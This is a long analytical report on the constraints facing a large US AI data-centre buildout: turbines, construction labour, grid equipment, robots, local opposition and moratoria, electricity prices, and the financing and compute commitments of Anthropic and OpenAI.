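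Bloomberg Opinion columnist Liam Denning argued in the Taipei Times that OpenAI's target of 250 GW by 2033 was infeasible. Over the past 15 years, the fastest sustained rate of building gas plants in the United States was 12.5 GW a year. Doubling that rate immediately would add only 200 GW in eight years, and OpenAI's competitors want tens of gigawatts too.

Denning's 15-year window leaves out the fastest period, the 2000s, when, as he notes, American companies built more than 200 GW of gas plants, an average of over 20 GW a year. Demand then stopped growing and many of the owners went bankrupt, which helps explain why turbine makers have been slow to expand this time. One company would still need about 31 GW a year to reach 250 GW in eight years, about 50% more than the average for the whole country in the 2000s.

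Denning put the cost of the turbines at $450 billion, or $1.8 billion per gigawatt, so he and Epoch AI roughly agree that generators are cheap compared with computers. But a higher bid only moves one buyer ahead of another, and manufacturers would need years to expand their factories and increase the total supply of turbines.

Stargate's plants also show that paying for generators doesn't guarantee working power on time. Its developers are building 6.8 GW of generation, more than anyone else by Cleanview's count, but its Abilene site had outages and fell behind Amazon's grid-powered site in Indiana. An OpenAI engineer told The Information that Crusoe's approach of failing and trying again had "definitely not been cheap".

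Epoch AI's argument is convincing for a company that wants another gigawatt or two by 2028. SpaceX already runs about 1.5 GW of its own turbines, and Anthropic paid to avoid a wait of several years. The argument also holds fairly well for the American industry up to 2030. Enverus's forecast implies about 62 GW of new US data-centre capacity by then, 22.5 GW of it with on-site power. The 62 GW would be enough for EPRI's 50 GW of American AI computing, but not for the 100 GW in Ostrovsky's projection.

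Denning is right about plans as large as 250 GW for one company, or a gigawatt a week. Piston engines, solar panels and more flexible data centres would reduce the number of turbines OpenAI needed, but probably not by enough. If Strazik's forecast is correct, a developer that wants large GE Vernova turbines by 2032 will have to reserve them before the end of 2027.

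## Are there enough workers and equipment, and could robots help?

A developer with a power supply still needs transformers, cooling equipment and thousands of workers to build the site. Many of those workers need years of training.

### From land to working servers

The developer first secures the land, permits and power, and orders the equipment that takes longest to arrive. Crews then level the ground, pour foundations, and put up steel frames and roofs. Other crews build the substation, where large power transformers lower the voltage of the incoming supply.

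Inside the building, electricians install switchgear, which routes power and isolates faults. They then install the smaller transformers and panels that feed the computer racks. Pipefitters connect the cooling pipes to pumps and chillers. Specialists test the power and cooling systems under load before technicians bring in the racks. The technicians then connect the racks with optical fibre and test them together. Epoch AI usually assumes that a building is working 150 days after its roof is finished, which leaves electrical and cooling crews little time.

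Electrical subcontractors receive 45–70% of a data centre's construction budget, according to a union estimate quoted by The Texas Tribune. Much of that money probably pays for equipment, because electrical workers are a much smaller share of the workforce. At Abilene, the electrical contractor Rosendin had about 1,800 workers at its peak, according to Bernstein (2026), in *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration*. The whole site had up to 9,000 workers.

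### How many workers does a gigawatt take?

OpenAI expects its Ohio campus to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years. At about 10 GW, the campus would grow by an average of 1.67 GW a year:

35,000 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 21,000 workers for each gigawatt added per year

21,000 × 52 ≈ 1.1 million workers for a gigawatt a week

The United States had 8.37 million construction workers in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Building a gigawatt a week would take 13% of them, equivalent to 37% of the 2.95 million who work for specialty contractors outside housebuilding, such as electrical and plumbing firms.

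This calculation assumes that all 35,000 people work at the same time for the full six years. Data Center Frontier warns against reading the figure that way. If it instead counts everyone who works on the campus at some point, and each job lasts one year, the campus needs only 3,500 person-years of work per gigawatt. Building a gigawatt a week would then employ about 182,000 people at a time, a sixth of the earlier estimate. If each job lasts two years, it would employ about 364,000.

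Other figures support the cumulative reading. OpenAI's 2024 proposal for a 5 GW campus estimated 14,000 construction jobs, or 2,800 per gigawatt, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The International Brotherhood of Boilermakers' *Portsmouth Consortium Data Center to employ skilled trades* puts the first phase in Ohio at about 10,000 construction jobs and spreads the 35,000 over several decades of building and maintenance.

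Abilene provides a better measure, because most of the work there is finished. Souders (2026), in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, reported nearly 20 million worker hours by June. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 10,000 person-years for a 1.2 GW site, or 8,300 per gigawatt. The true figure may differ somewhat, because the site was not complete and some of the hours may belong to the expansion next door.

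CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* uses similar numbers in its model of labour demand. It assumes 5 person-years for each megawatt of data-centre capacity and 6 for each megawatt of new power generation. At these rates, the Ohio campus and its 9.2 GW of planned gas plants would need about 105,000 person-years of work, so each of the 35,000 jobs would last three years on average.

Estimates based on the whole economy are much higher. Goldman Sachs calculated that data-centre construction had added 319,000 US jobs above the industry's trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in its June estimate, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026). At about $10 billion per gigawatt,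 excluding chips, that pays for 10.5 GW a year, which implies about 30,000 jobs for each gigawatt added per year. The Goldman Sachs figure may include work on power lines and other projects, and some of the extra jobs may be unrelated to data centres.

| Basis | Workers for each GW added per year | Workers for 52 GW a year | Share of US construction jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, one-year jobs | 3,500 | 182,000 | 2% |
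| CSIS, data centres only | 5,000 | 260,000 | 3% |
| Abilene, hours worked | 8,300 | 430,000 | 5% |
| CSIS, with power plants | 11,000 | 570,000 | 7% |
| Ohio, all jobs at once | 21,000 | 1.1 million | 13% |
| Goldman Sachs and construction spending | 30,000 | 1.6 million | 19% |

The most credible estimate for on-site work is 430,000 to 570,000 workers, because it is based on hours worked at a real site and on a model that roughly agrees with them. At the same rates, adding 15 GW a year in the United States, enough for 60 GW in four years, would take 125,000 to 165,000 workers.

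### Can builders find them?

Construction firms have more trouble hiring electricians than any other workers, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis*. Of the firms with openings for electricians, 81% had trouble filling them. Labour shortages were also the most common cause of delay across all kinds of construction. A lack of workers had held up projects at 42% of firms, compared with 29% for electrical equipment. The association has a reason to stress the shortage because it wants more public money for training. In the same survey, 37% of firms said they had cut their workforce by at least 5% in the past year.

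Workers are moving between parts of the construction industry. In the year to October, specialty contractors outside housebuilding added 101,000 workers, while those in housebuilding lost 36,000. In November, construction unemployment fell to 3.2%, the lowest for that month since at least 2000, according to Contractor's *Construction Unemployment Falls to 3.2%, Putting Pressure on Wages* (2026). However, job openings fell by 51,000 in October, though there were still 63,000 more than a year earlier, according to Contractor's *Construction Job Openings Fall to 259,000 in October*.

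AI companies can afford to outbid other builders for workers. A builder in Abilene told the Tribune that the data centre offered electricians twice what his subcontractors could pay, and that his electrician had lost two lead men to it. If a worker there costs $100,000 a year, doubling everyone's pay would add about $1 billion to a site that costs $48–60 billion, including its computers. Employers can also recruit from elsewhere. Rosendin's workers in West Texas came from 37 states. In upstate New York, the builder of an Anthropic site was competing with a football stadium for electricians and asked the local union for the names of travelling ones, according to The Indian Express.

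Higher pay moves qualified electricians between projects much faster than it produces new ones. An apprenticeship takes four to five years, so someone who starts in December 2026 will qualify in late 2030 or 2031. Training more apprentices requires more instructors, who CSIS found often earn $50,000–70,000 when they could make $80,000–120,000 on a site. Google's *Investing in workforce, energy infrastructure and the policies needed* describes a programme to train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices, which should help more after 2030 than before. Immigration enforcement has made the shortage worse, and 16% of the contractors surveyed said their subcontractors had lost workers because of it.

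In a letter to the White House, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that the company's five-year plans would need about 20% of the existing US workforce of specialised electricians, mechanics and similar tradespeople (Lehane, 2025). The letter asked for federal help with training, so OpenAI had a reason to choose a high figure. But if the estimate is right, five companies with plans that large would need roughly all of these workers, so it would be hard for several companies to expand at once.

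The labour shortage has not stopped data-centre construction from growing so far. A trade group estimated that the industry would need 349,000 more workers in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The industry added only 93,000 in the year to November, yet spending on data-centre construction nearly doubled in the year to October.

### Transformers, switchgear and cooling

In mid-2025, US buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 44 weeks for switchgear, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*. A year later, the average wait for transformers was about the same, but the largest took three to five years, and some suppliers had sold out of switchgear through 2028, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* (2026). Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts 2026 waits at more than one year for most power transformers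 and more than two years for the largest.

Smaller transformers, which lower the voltage again before power reaches homes and offices, have become easier to get, according to Power Magazine. But data centres need similar equipment in large numbers. Wood Mackenzie expects the largest cloud companies to need 9,395 ground-mounted transformers in 2030, six times as many as in 2025, and expects their need for switchgear to grow by a similar amount. Some manufacturers have demanded that customers with year-old orders pay 20% more for on-time delivery, according to the American Public Power Association.

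New factories should help with transformers sooner than with gas turbines. Rystad expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of transformer manufacturing capacity to open in 2026, with the largest share in the United States. One GVA of transformers can carry about a gigawatt. Power for a data centre usually passes through at least two large transformers, one at the power plant and one at the site's substation, so 52 GW a year would require at least 104 GVA, plus spares. The new factories could supply that at full capacity, but utilities also need transformers.

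Wood Mackenzie's forecasts also suggest that waits for equipment will slow the buildout without stopping it. Its main forecast is that US data centres of all kinds will grow from 24 GW in 2026 to 110 GW in 2030, or to about 95 GW if long waits for equipment and grid connections continue. The lower forecast still adds about 18 GW a year, but Altman's gigawatt a week would be nearly three times as fast.

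Cooling equipment appears to be less scarce, but some companies are still taking steps to avoid delays. Anthropic has begun buying cooling systems itself so that the companies building its sites can install them sooner. At Abilene, Crusoe had equipment on site by the time the electricians were ready to install it.

### Building more of the site in a factory

A Rosendin subsidiary assembled 60% of Abilene's electrical infrastructure into modules away from the site, so crews only had to put them in place and connect them. Rosendin's president, Justin Tinoco, said this greatly reduced the labour needed on site. If the other 40% took all 1,800 of Rosendin's workers, doing everything on site might have taken as many as 4,500. This is an upper estimate because installing the modules also took labour.

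Factory assembly still takes labour, but workers can repeat the same task indoors, close to home and in shifts. An employer can train someone to assemble one type of module much faster than it can train a qualified electrician. A factory can also start building modules before the site has a roof. Modules do not relieve the shortage of transformers and switchgear, because they contain the same parts.

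### What construction robots can do

Robots already do a few repetitive outdoor jobs and some measuring. Automated rigs drive the steel piles that hold up solar panels, and small wheeled robots print the positions of walls and pipes on concrete floors. When the American power company AES introduced its panel-installing robot, Maximo, in 2024, it said the machine could cut installation time and cost by as much as half. That estimate comes from the manufacturer and covers one task on open ground. Maximo helps little at the many sites that will run on gas.

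Robots that move servers would save less construction labour, because the racks arrive already assembled. Most of the remaining work is harder to automate. Electricians and pipefitters work in crowded rooms, where each connection is slightly different and a mistake can damage expensive equipment.

Speeding up one task also has a limited effect on the total labor a site needs. If robots doubled productivity in work that makes up a fifth of a site's hours, the site would need only 10% fewer workers. Still, 51% of contractors surveyed expect AI and robotics to have a positive effect on the industry over the next five years, while 8% expect a negative one.

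SoftBank wants to go much further and have a company called Roze build data centres with autonomous robots. Quartz (2026) reported in April that SoftBank planned to list Roze in the United States at a target value of about $100 billion. At the time, Roze had not shipped a product or published any revenue, according to Capacity (2026). SoftBank could test the robots at OpenAI's Ohio campus, which its subsidiary SB Energy is building. Until Roze publishes results from a real site, its target value is better evidence of SoftBank's ambition than of what the robots can do.

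### Could robots build the whole supply chain?

For Altman's idea of self-replicating data centres to work, robots would first have to do skilled jobs, such as wiring switchgear, with little supervision, and factories would have to produce them in large numbers. The robots would then build power plants and data centres, which would run the AI that controls more robots. For this growth to sustain itself, robots would also have to build and operate the factories that make chips, turbines, transformers and more robots.

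The number of robots needed for construction is not an obvious obstacle. If a robot worked at half a person's speed for 7,000 hours a year, it would do as much as 1.75 people working 2,000 hours each. At that rate, about 250,000 robots could replace the 430,000 workers in the Abilene estimate, and the world's carmakers produce about that many vehicles in a day.

Robots' skill is a harder problem, but it could improve quickly. Once software can control one robot well enough to wire a switchboard, a company can copy it to every robot of the same type, whereas each new apprentice has to learn the trade from the beginning.

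Building chip factories is probably the slowest step. Even if robots halved the usual construction time of two to four years, engineers would then have to get a very difficult manufacturing process working reliably. The factories would also depend on the existing supply of lithography machines until robots could build those too. If capable robots arrived in 2028, the first chips from a factory they built would probably come in 2030 or later.

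Robots could help with solar farms, factory modules and routine site work much earlier, because none of these requires rebuilding the whole supply chain. They would not shorten the wait for permits. In Ohio, OpenAI's later phases depend on a 50-mile transmission line that the state's Power Siting Board must approve before construction.

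## Will communities and governments allow it?

Local authorities issue most of the permits a US data centre needs, so President Trump's support for the industry does little for a developer whose town council refuses one. In an August 2026 poll reported by Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home. Opinion was roughly evenly split a year earlier.

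### How many projects have opponents stopped?

The most widely quoted count of data center projects blocked or delayed by local opposition comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* report found at least 75 such projects worth about $130 billion in three months, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The second-quarter count was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

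The developers had not given up on all 45, despite that headline. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counts a project as blocked if an authority refuses a permit or the developer withdraws because of opposition, and as delayed if it has missed its original schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Only $18 billion of the $64 billion it recorded through March 2025 was blocked.

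Two other trackers count only cancellations:

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September | Cancelled | Not stated | At least $260 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

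*Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that half of Heatmap Pro's dollar total for cancelled projects came in the third quarter. That is twice Relae's figure for the same three months, reported in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Neither dollar total is precise, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. The trackers also have to judge why a project failed, and a developer that blames its neighbours may also have lacked a tenant or a grid connection.

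### State moratoria

On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. Her executive order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use 50 MW or more, with exceptions for hospitals, research centres and schools. During the pause, regulators are to write rules on electricity costs, water and noise. The order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). But the largest AI sites had not been going to New York, as AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) noted, so the order matters more as a precedent than for the capacity it removes. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in the spring, but its governor vetoed it to save a project in a former mill town.

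Texas has far more capacity at stake. On 3 August its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres waiting for grid connections. The grid operator, ERCOT, then stopped its first group study of large users and stopped giving new data centres of 75 MW or more approval to start drawing power. In September Abbott also halted their environmental permits.

The state resumed issuing permits in mid-November, but by 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. By then, ERCOT had put 204 projects, totalling 66.4 GW, in the top tier of its queue. A long pause could delay even finished buildings unless they have their own generators, as the Stargate site in Shackelford County does.

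Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January. She plans to block all new data-center approvals until the legislature passes rules on power, water, tax breaks and public participation, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval. A bill backed by a majority of the Texas senate would set rules from September 2027.

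### Local bans and the courts

More than 500 local jurisdictions had adopted moratoria or bans on data centres before the November elections, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Some acted before anyone had proposed a data centre there. Independence County in Arkansas, for example, has banned them through 2031 because of its limited water supply (Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

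Lordstown, Ohio, banned new data centres but exempted SoftBank's Stargate factory. A developer that had submitted its plan a few days before the ban sued to make the village consider it. On 20 October the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously sided with the village (Beck, 2026, *Ohio Justices Say Moratorium Ends Data Center Site Plan*). A developer in Ohio may therefore be subject to a ban passed after it applied.

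A developer that already has approval is in a stronger position. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters backed a ban on data centres above 25 MW, but the developer Prologis was already building a 250 MW one. It has sued the city, arguing that a zoning certificate from December 2025 and the $42.3 million it has invested give it the right to finish (WCPO's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (2026)). The court has not ruled, but many states protect such approvals, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

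A lawsuit can also pressure a small town into accepting a data centre. Saline Township in Michigan wanted to refuse one, and the developer and some landowners sued it. The township settled in return for limits on water use and money for its fire department and public buildings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Michigan township sued by AI data center builder and disgruntled residents*. The site is now part of Stargate, with 1.4 GW planned.

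Residents sue too. In Wilmington, Ohio, a federal judge ordered the city to redo its zoning for a $4 billion Amazon project after neighbours complained that the city had not given proper public notice (WYSO's *Federal judge* (2026)). In November the city's voters rejected four measures that would have rezoned land for data centres.

### The November 2026 elections

Voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria, among other restrictions. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. Support crossed party lines, and restrictions won by an average of 49 percentage points (Trish, 2026, *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*).

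The effect on races between candidates is less certain. In Texas, Hinojosa attacked Abbott's record on data centres. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won 50% to 45.1%. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress.

But about two-thirds of those voters were Democrats, many of whom would have voted for the same candidates anyway. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that the economy and high prices ranked higher among voters' concerns. Republicans also lost ground across the country that day. The ballot measures are much better evidence of what voters want, because they were only about data centres. Politicians may still act on the belief that Husted and Abbott lost their jobs because of the issue, whether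 or not they did.

### How a data centre changes other people's bills

Higher electricity bills are the most common complaint. A bill covers the electricity itself and a share of the fixed cost of the grid. A data centre can lower other customers' share by paying part of the cost of existing lines.

Suppose a utility sells 30 TWh a year and has fixed costs of $1.5 billion, or 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A gigawatt data centre adds 6 TWh of sales. If the existing grid can serve it, the fixed cost falls to about 4.2 cents per kilowatt-hour ($1.5 billion ÷ 36 TWh), which saves a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours about $83 a year. If the utility has to spend another $500 million a year on new lines and spreads that cost evenly over all its sales, the charge rises to about 5.6 cents and the household pays about $56 more a year. The household breaks even if the new lines cost $300 million a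 year. If the data centre closes early or never uses the power it asked for, other customers have to pay for the equipment built for it.

Data centres can also raise the price of the electricity itself. When demand grows faster than supply, more expensive power plants set the market price, and everyone who buys in that market pays it. PJM's auctions for future capacity work this way, so a household can pay more because of a data centre several states away, even if the data centre's owner paid for all the power lines that serve it.

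### Have bills gone up?

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that, after inflation, retail electricity prices tended to fall between 2019 and 2024 in the US states where demand grew most. This is consistent with new users sharing existing costs, but it does not prove that data centres lowered prices, because companies also choose places where power is cheap and plentiful. The IEA has so far found no clear relationship between data-centre growth and electricity prices.

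PJM's independent market monitor, however, estimated that data centres caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale power prices, or 19 percentage points. If wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill, data centres would have raised the bill by up to about 10% once the increase reached customers.

These findings are compatible. The Berkeley comparison covers years when many states had spare capacity, while PJM is now short of it. Retail prices also lag wholesale prices, so a study that ends in 2024 would miss most of the recent increase. People in regions with spare power plants and lines have less reason to worry about their bills than PJM's customers do.

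### Water, noise and air pollution

Data centres can strain a local water system even when they use little by national standards. Tom's Hardware describes one project that used 29 million gallons over 15 months, which neighbours did not know until their water pressure dropped. That is about 64,000 gallons a day, roughly what 200 American homes use. Cooling systems that recirculate their water need much less, and Microsoft compares its new design's water use to a restaurant's.

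Noise is harder to judge because most of the public evidence comes from complaints. Residents of Jerome Township, Ohio, described a constant "industrial buzz" from two Amazon data centres. A township trustee conceded that the sites might comply with the legal limit as officials measure it (WVXU, *Jerome Township puts pause on new data center development for nine months*, 2025). A limit based only on loudness may not reflect how disturbing a constant hum is.

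Air pollution comes mainly from on-site gas plants. Tom's Hardware reports that 59 turbines without permits at Colossus 2 released thousands of tons of pollutants, mostly into Black communities in Mississippi. Regulators have authorised a 35-turbine Amazon plant to emit up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, though actual emissions may be lower. Developers who build gas plants to avoid a long wait for the grid therefore give neighbours another reason to object.

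### Who has agreed to pay?

In March 2026 several of the largest technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centres need. Anthropic has separately promised to cover grid costs, and OpenAI published commitments in November. These promises are voluntary, and regulators and customers can enforce them only where a contract, a permit or a utility's official rates contain the same terms.

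Some contracts shift costs to the company building the data center. Meta has agreed to buy 7 GW of power from Entergy Louisiana for its Hyperion campus, and the utility claims that Meta's payments will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Entergy profits from the deal, so regulators should check that estimate against what Entergy spends on new power plants and lines.

State rules can bind every developer. Ohio's utility regulator has approved a separate tariff for data centres. Texas is considering a standard contract that would make large users pay the full cost of their connections and a minimum charge based on the power they reserve. This would prevent them from requesting a gigawatt, using half of it and leaving other customers to cover the rest. The contract was still open for comment in December. New York's order proposes a fund that developers would pay into for grid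 improvements, but the state has not yet created it.

A data centre can raise market electricity prices even if its owner pays for the grid connection. To offset that, the company has to add new power supply at about the same time as its demand, or cut its use when the grid is short of power. In PJM, new plants may not arrive until 2032, so even companies that keep their promises could raise other people's bills for several years.

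### How much capacity has opposition removed?

In 2025, opposition led developers to cancel at least 25 projects that would have needed 4.7 GW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The 2026 figures are mostly in dollars, so converting them to gigawatts requires a price per gigawatt. The Saline project cost $16 billion for 1.4 GW, and a 300 MW proposal in Virginia was worth $3 billion. Both come to $10–11 billion per gigawatt, about the cost of the buildings without the computers. At that price, the $260 billion that Heatmap counted represents 23 to 26 GW. If the announced values include computers, at $40–50 billion per gigawatt, the total is 5 to 7 GW. The higher range is more likely for early proposals, because a developer without a tenant does not yet know which computers the site will hold.

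Developers would not have built all of the cancelled projects anyway. At completion rates of 25–50%, those projects would have added between 1 and 13 GW.

Some of that capacity will also move to other sites. In May 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project near Buckeye, Arizona, and three months later it announced a similar one in the same area. Data Center Watch counts the two separately, so the first is still listed as blocked and makes up more than three-quarters of the blocked investment in the tracker's first report. One project can't show what share of blocked capacity typically moves, and moving has become harder now that so many places have bans. But if half the capacity moves, the lasting loss from the first nine months of 2026 is about 0.6 to 7 GW. Even 7 GW is less than six months of construction at 15 GW a year, the pace that would give the United States 60 GW in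 four years.

The trend is more serious than the total so far. If cancellations continued at the third-quarter rate of $130 billion, the same method, with the higher range of gigawatts, would give a lasting loss of roughly 6 to 13 GW a year. Developers could propose more sites, as they have so far, but each would need its own permits and a place in the connection queue.

Most sites due by 2028 already have their main approvals, so opposition is a bigger threat to the capacity that companies want in 2029 and 2030. Texas is the main exception, because ERCOT's pause also covers sites that are ready to switch on.

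## Can the companies pay for it?

Companies must pay most of the cost of a data centre before it has any customers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta can cover much of this cost from their existing businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors, lenders and suppliers. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. Outsiders can now compare the company's revenue with what it owes for computing.

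### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that a typical AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the other $14 billion pays for the building, land, labour, and electrical and cooling equipment. The same data centre costs closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

The cost of a gigawatt also depends on the generation of chips. The broker Bernstein put it at $35 billion, or $5.9 million per rack of GB200s, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). That would buy about 5,900 racks, with 169 kilowatts for each. A rack draws about 140 kilowatts, so Bernstein's gigawatt probably includes cooling. For Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, the server maker Foxconn estimated $47 billion per gigawatt, with 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, according to Wccftech's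 *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

| Estimate | Computing hardware | Building, power and cooling | Total per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per GW of facility power | About $20 billion | About $10 billion | About $30 billion |
| Bernstein, GB200 | $20 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion |
| Epoch AI, per GW of IT power | $30 billion | $14 billion | $44 billion |
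| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | $32 billion | $15 billion | $47 billion |
| Nvidia | Not stated | Not stated | $50–60 billion |

Hardware accounts for nearly all of the difference between Bernstein's and Foxconn's estimates. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure was higher because Nvidia was anticipating later, more expensive GPUs.

Epoch AI's figure does not include a power plant. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on generation and $4.2 billion on transmission lines for a campus in Ohio, according to Deutscher. That is about $4.7 billion per gigawatt for the campus's 8 GW of IT power.

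At $30–50 billion per gigawatt, 10 GW costs $300–500 billion, 30 GW costs $0.9–1.5 trillion, and 250 GW costs $7.5–12.5 trillion. The world's economic output in 2025 was $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so 250 GW would cost 6–11% of that.

### What a gigawatt has to earn

An owner has to recover the cost of the equipment, with interest, before it wears out or becomes obsolete. The yearly payment that does this is:

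cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where r is the interest rate and n the lifetime in years. Suppose the chips last five years, the building lasts 15, and money costs 9% a year, the standard rate on notes that Anthropic can issue to its supplier Broadcom. For electricity, Epoch AI assumes that servers use 71% of their capacity, with a PUE of 1.14 and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. A gigawatt of IT power then costs:

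Chips: $30 billion × 0.257 ≈ $7.7 billion a year

Building: $14 billion × 0.124 ≈ $1.7 billion a year

Electricity: 7.1 TWh × $83 million ≈ $0.6 billion a year

The total is about $10 billion a year, before maintenance, staff and taxes. Epoch AI's model includes those costs but comes to only $8.5 billion, so its equipment prices must be lower. In the same model, the cost rises to about $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

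An AI company needs more than $10 billion of revenue a year per gigawatt, because it also has to pay to sell its product. Marketing and partner fees take about 19 cents of each dollar Anthropic earns, judging by the accounts that Tom's Hardware analysed. Each gigawatt therefore has to bring in about $12 billion a year, not counting the developer's staff costs or any profit for the landlord. At that rate, 10 GW requires $120 billion a year, 30 GW requires $360 billion, and 250 GW requires $3 trillion.

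OpenAI earned about $11 billion per gigawatt at the end of 2025, slightly less than this. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. If it had 3.5 GW by then, it earned about $19 billion per gigawatt.

### Anthropic's accounts

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and spent $8.9 billion on computing. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares, and similar instruments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The operating loss, which excludes such changes, was $693 million.

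Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing when demand exceeded the capacity it had under contract. Short-term computing costs much more than capacity under long contracts, so the excess demand may explain part of the loss.

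Anthropic could also draw on about $250 billion in cash and credit. On 30 September it had $146.6 billion available, including bank credit lines. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70–78 each. Demand was strong enough that the company and its founders sold 980 million at $83, which brought Anthropic about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A separate sale to business partners was to bring in another $26 billion.

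### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Reports of Anthropic's computing commitments range from $518 billion to $901 billion, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential prospectus, reported in September | Minimum and expected spending with six partners |
| $542–567 billion | Public S-1, 26 October | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
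| $782–807 billion | Journalists' sums of deals named in the S-1 | Minimums, maximums and estimates added together |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases through 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same, updated |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom add up to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total. The rest was for AMD hardware and a rental agreement with SpaceX's xAI.

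According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), the reserved capacity in the second figure consists of Google's TPU chips, for which Anthropic has made no fixed commitment. The journalists' sums also include those chips. Without them, the named deals come to about $657 billion, roughly $240 billion less than the total in the 2 November amendment. Part of the difference is contracts that the sums left out, such as a $50 billion deal with the cloud company Fluidstack reported by The Indian Express.

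The later totals are the best measure of what Anthropic has signed, but not all of the commitments are firm. Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. The remaining amount, about $682 billion or 76%, has no such rights or conditions attached. The SpaceX agreement, worth up to $120.5 billion, is the easiest large one to leave because either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

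Part of the rest is minimum payments. Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay any shortfall, according to Mint's *Explained*. If it used only $80 billion of computing, it would still owe the other $30 billion.

In addition to the $900.9 billion, Anthropic expects to pay $150–175 billion under agreements without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). The S-1's table of contractual obligations covers only $320 billion, so readers can underestimate the total.

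Anthropic's compute payments start at a manageable level, then rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's $250 billion would cover more than half of what is due by the end of 2030, even without any revenue, but the company would also have to pay staff and partners.

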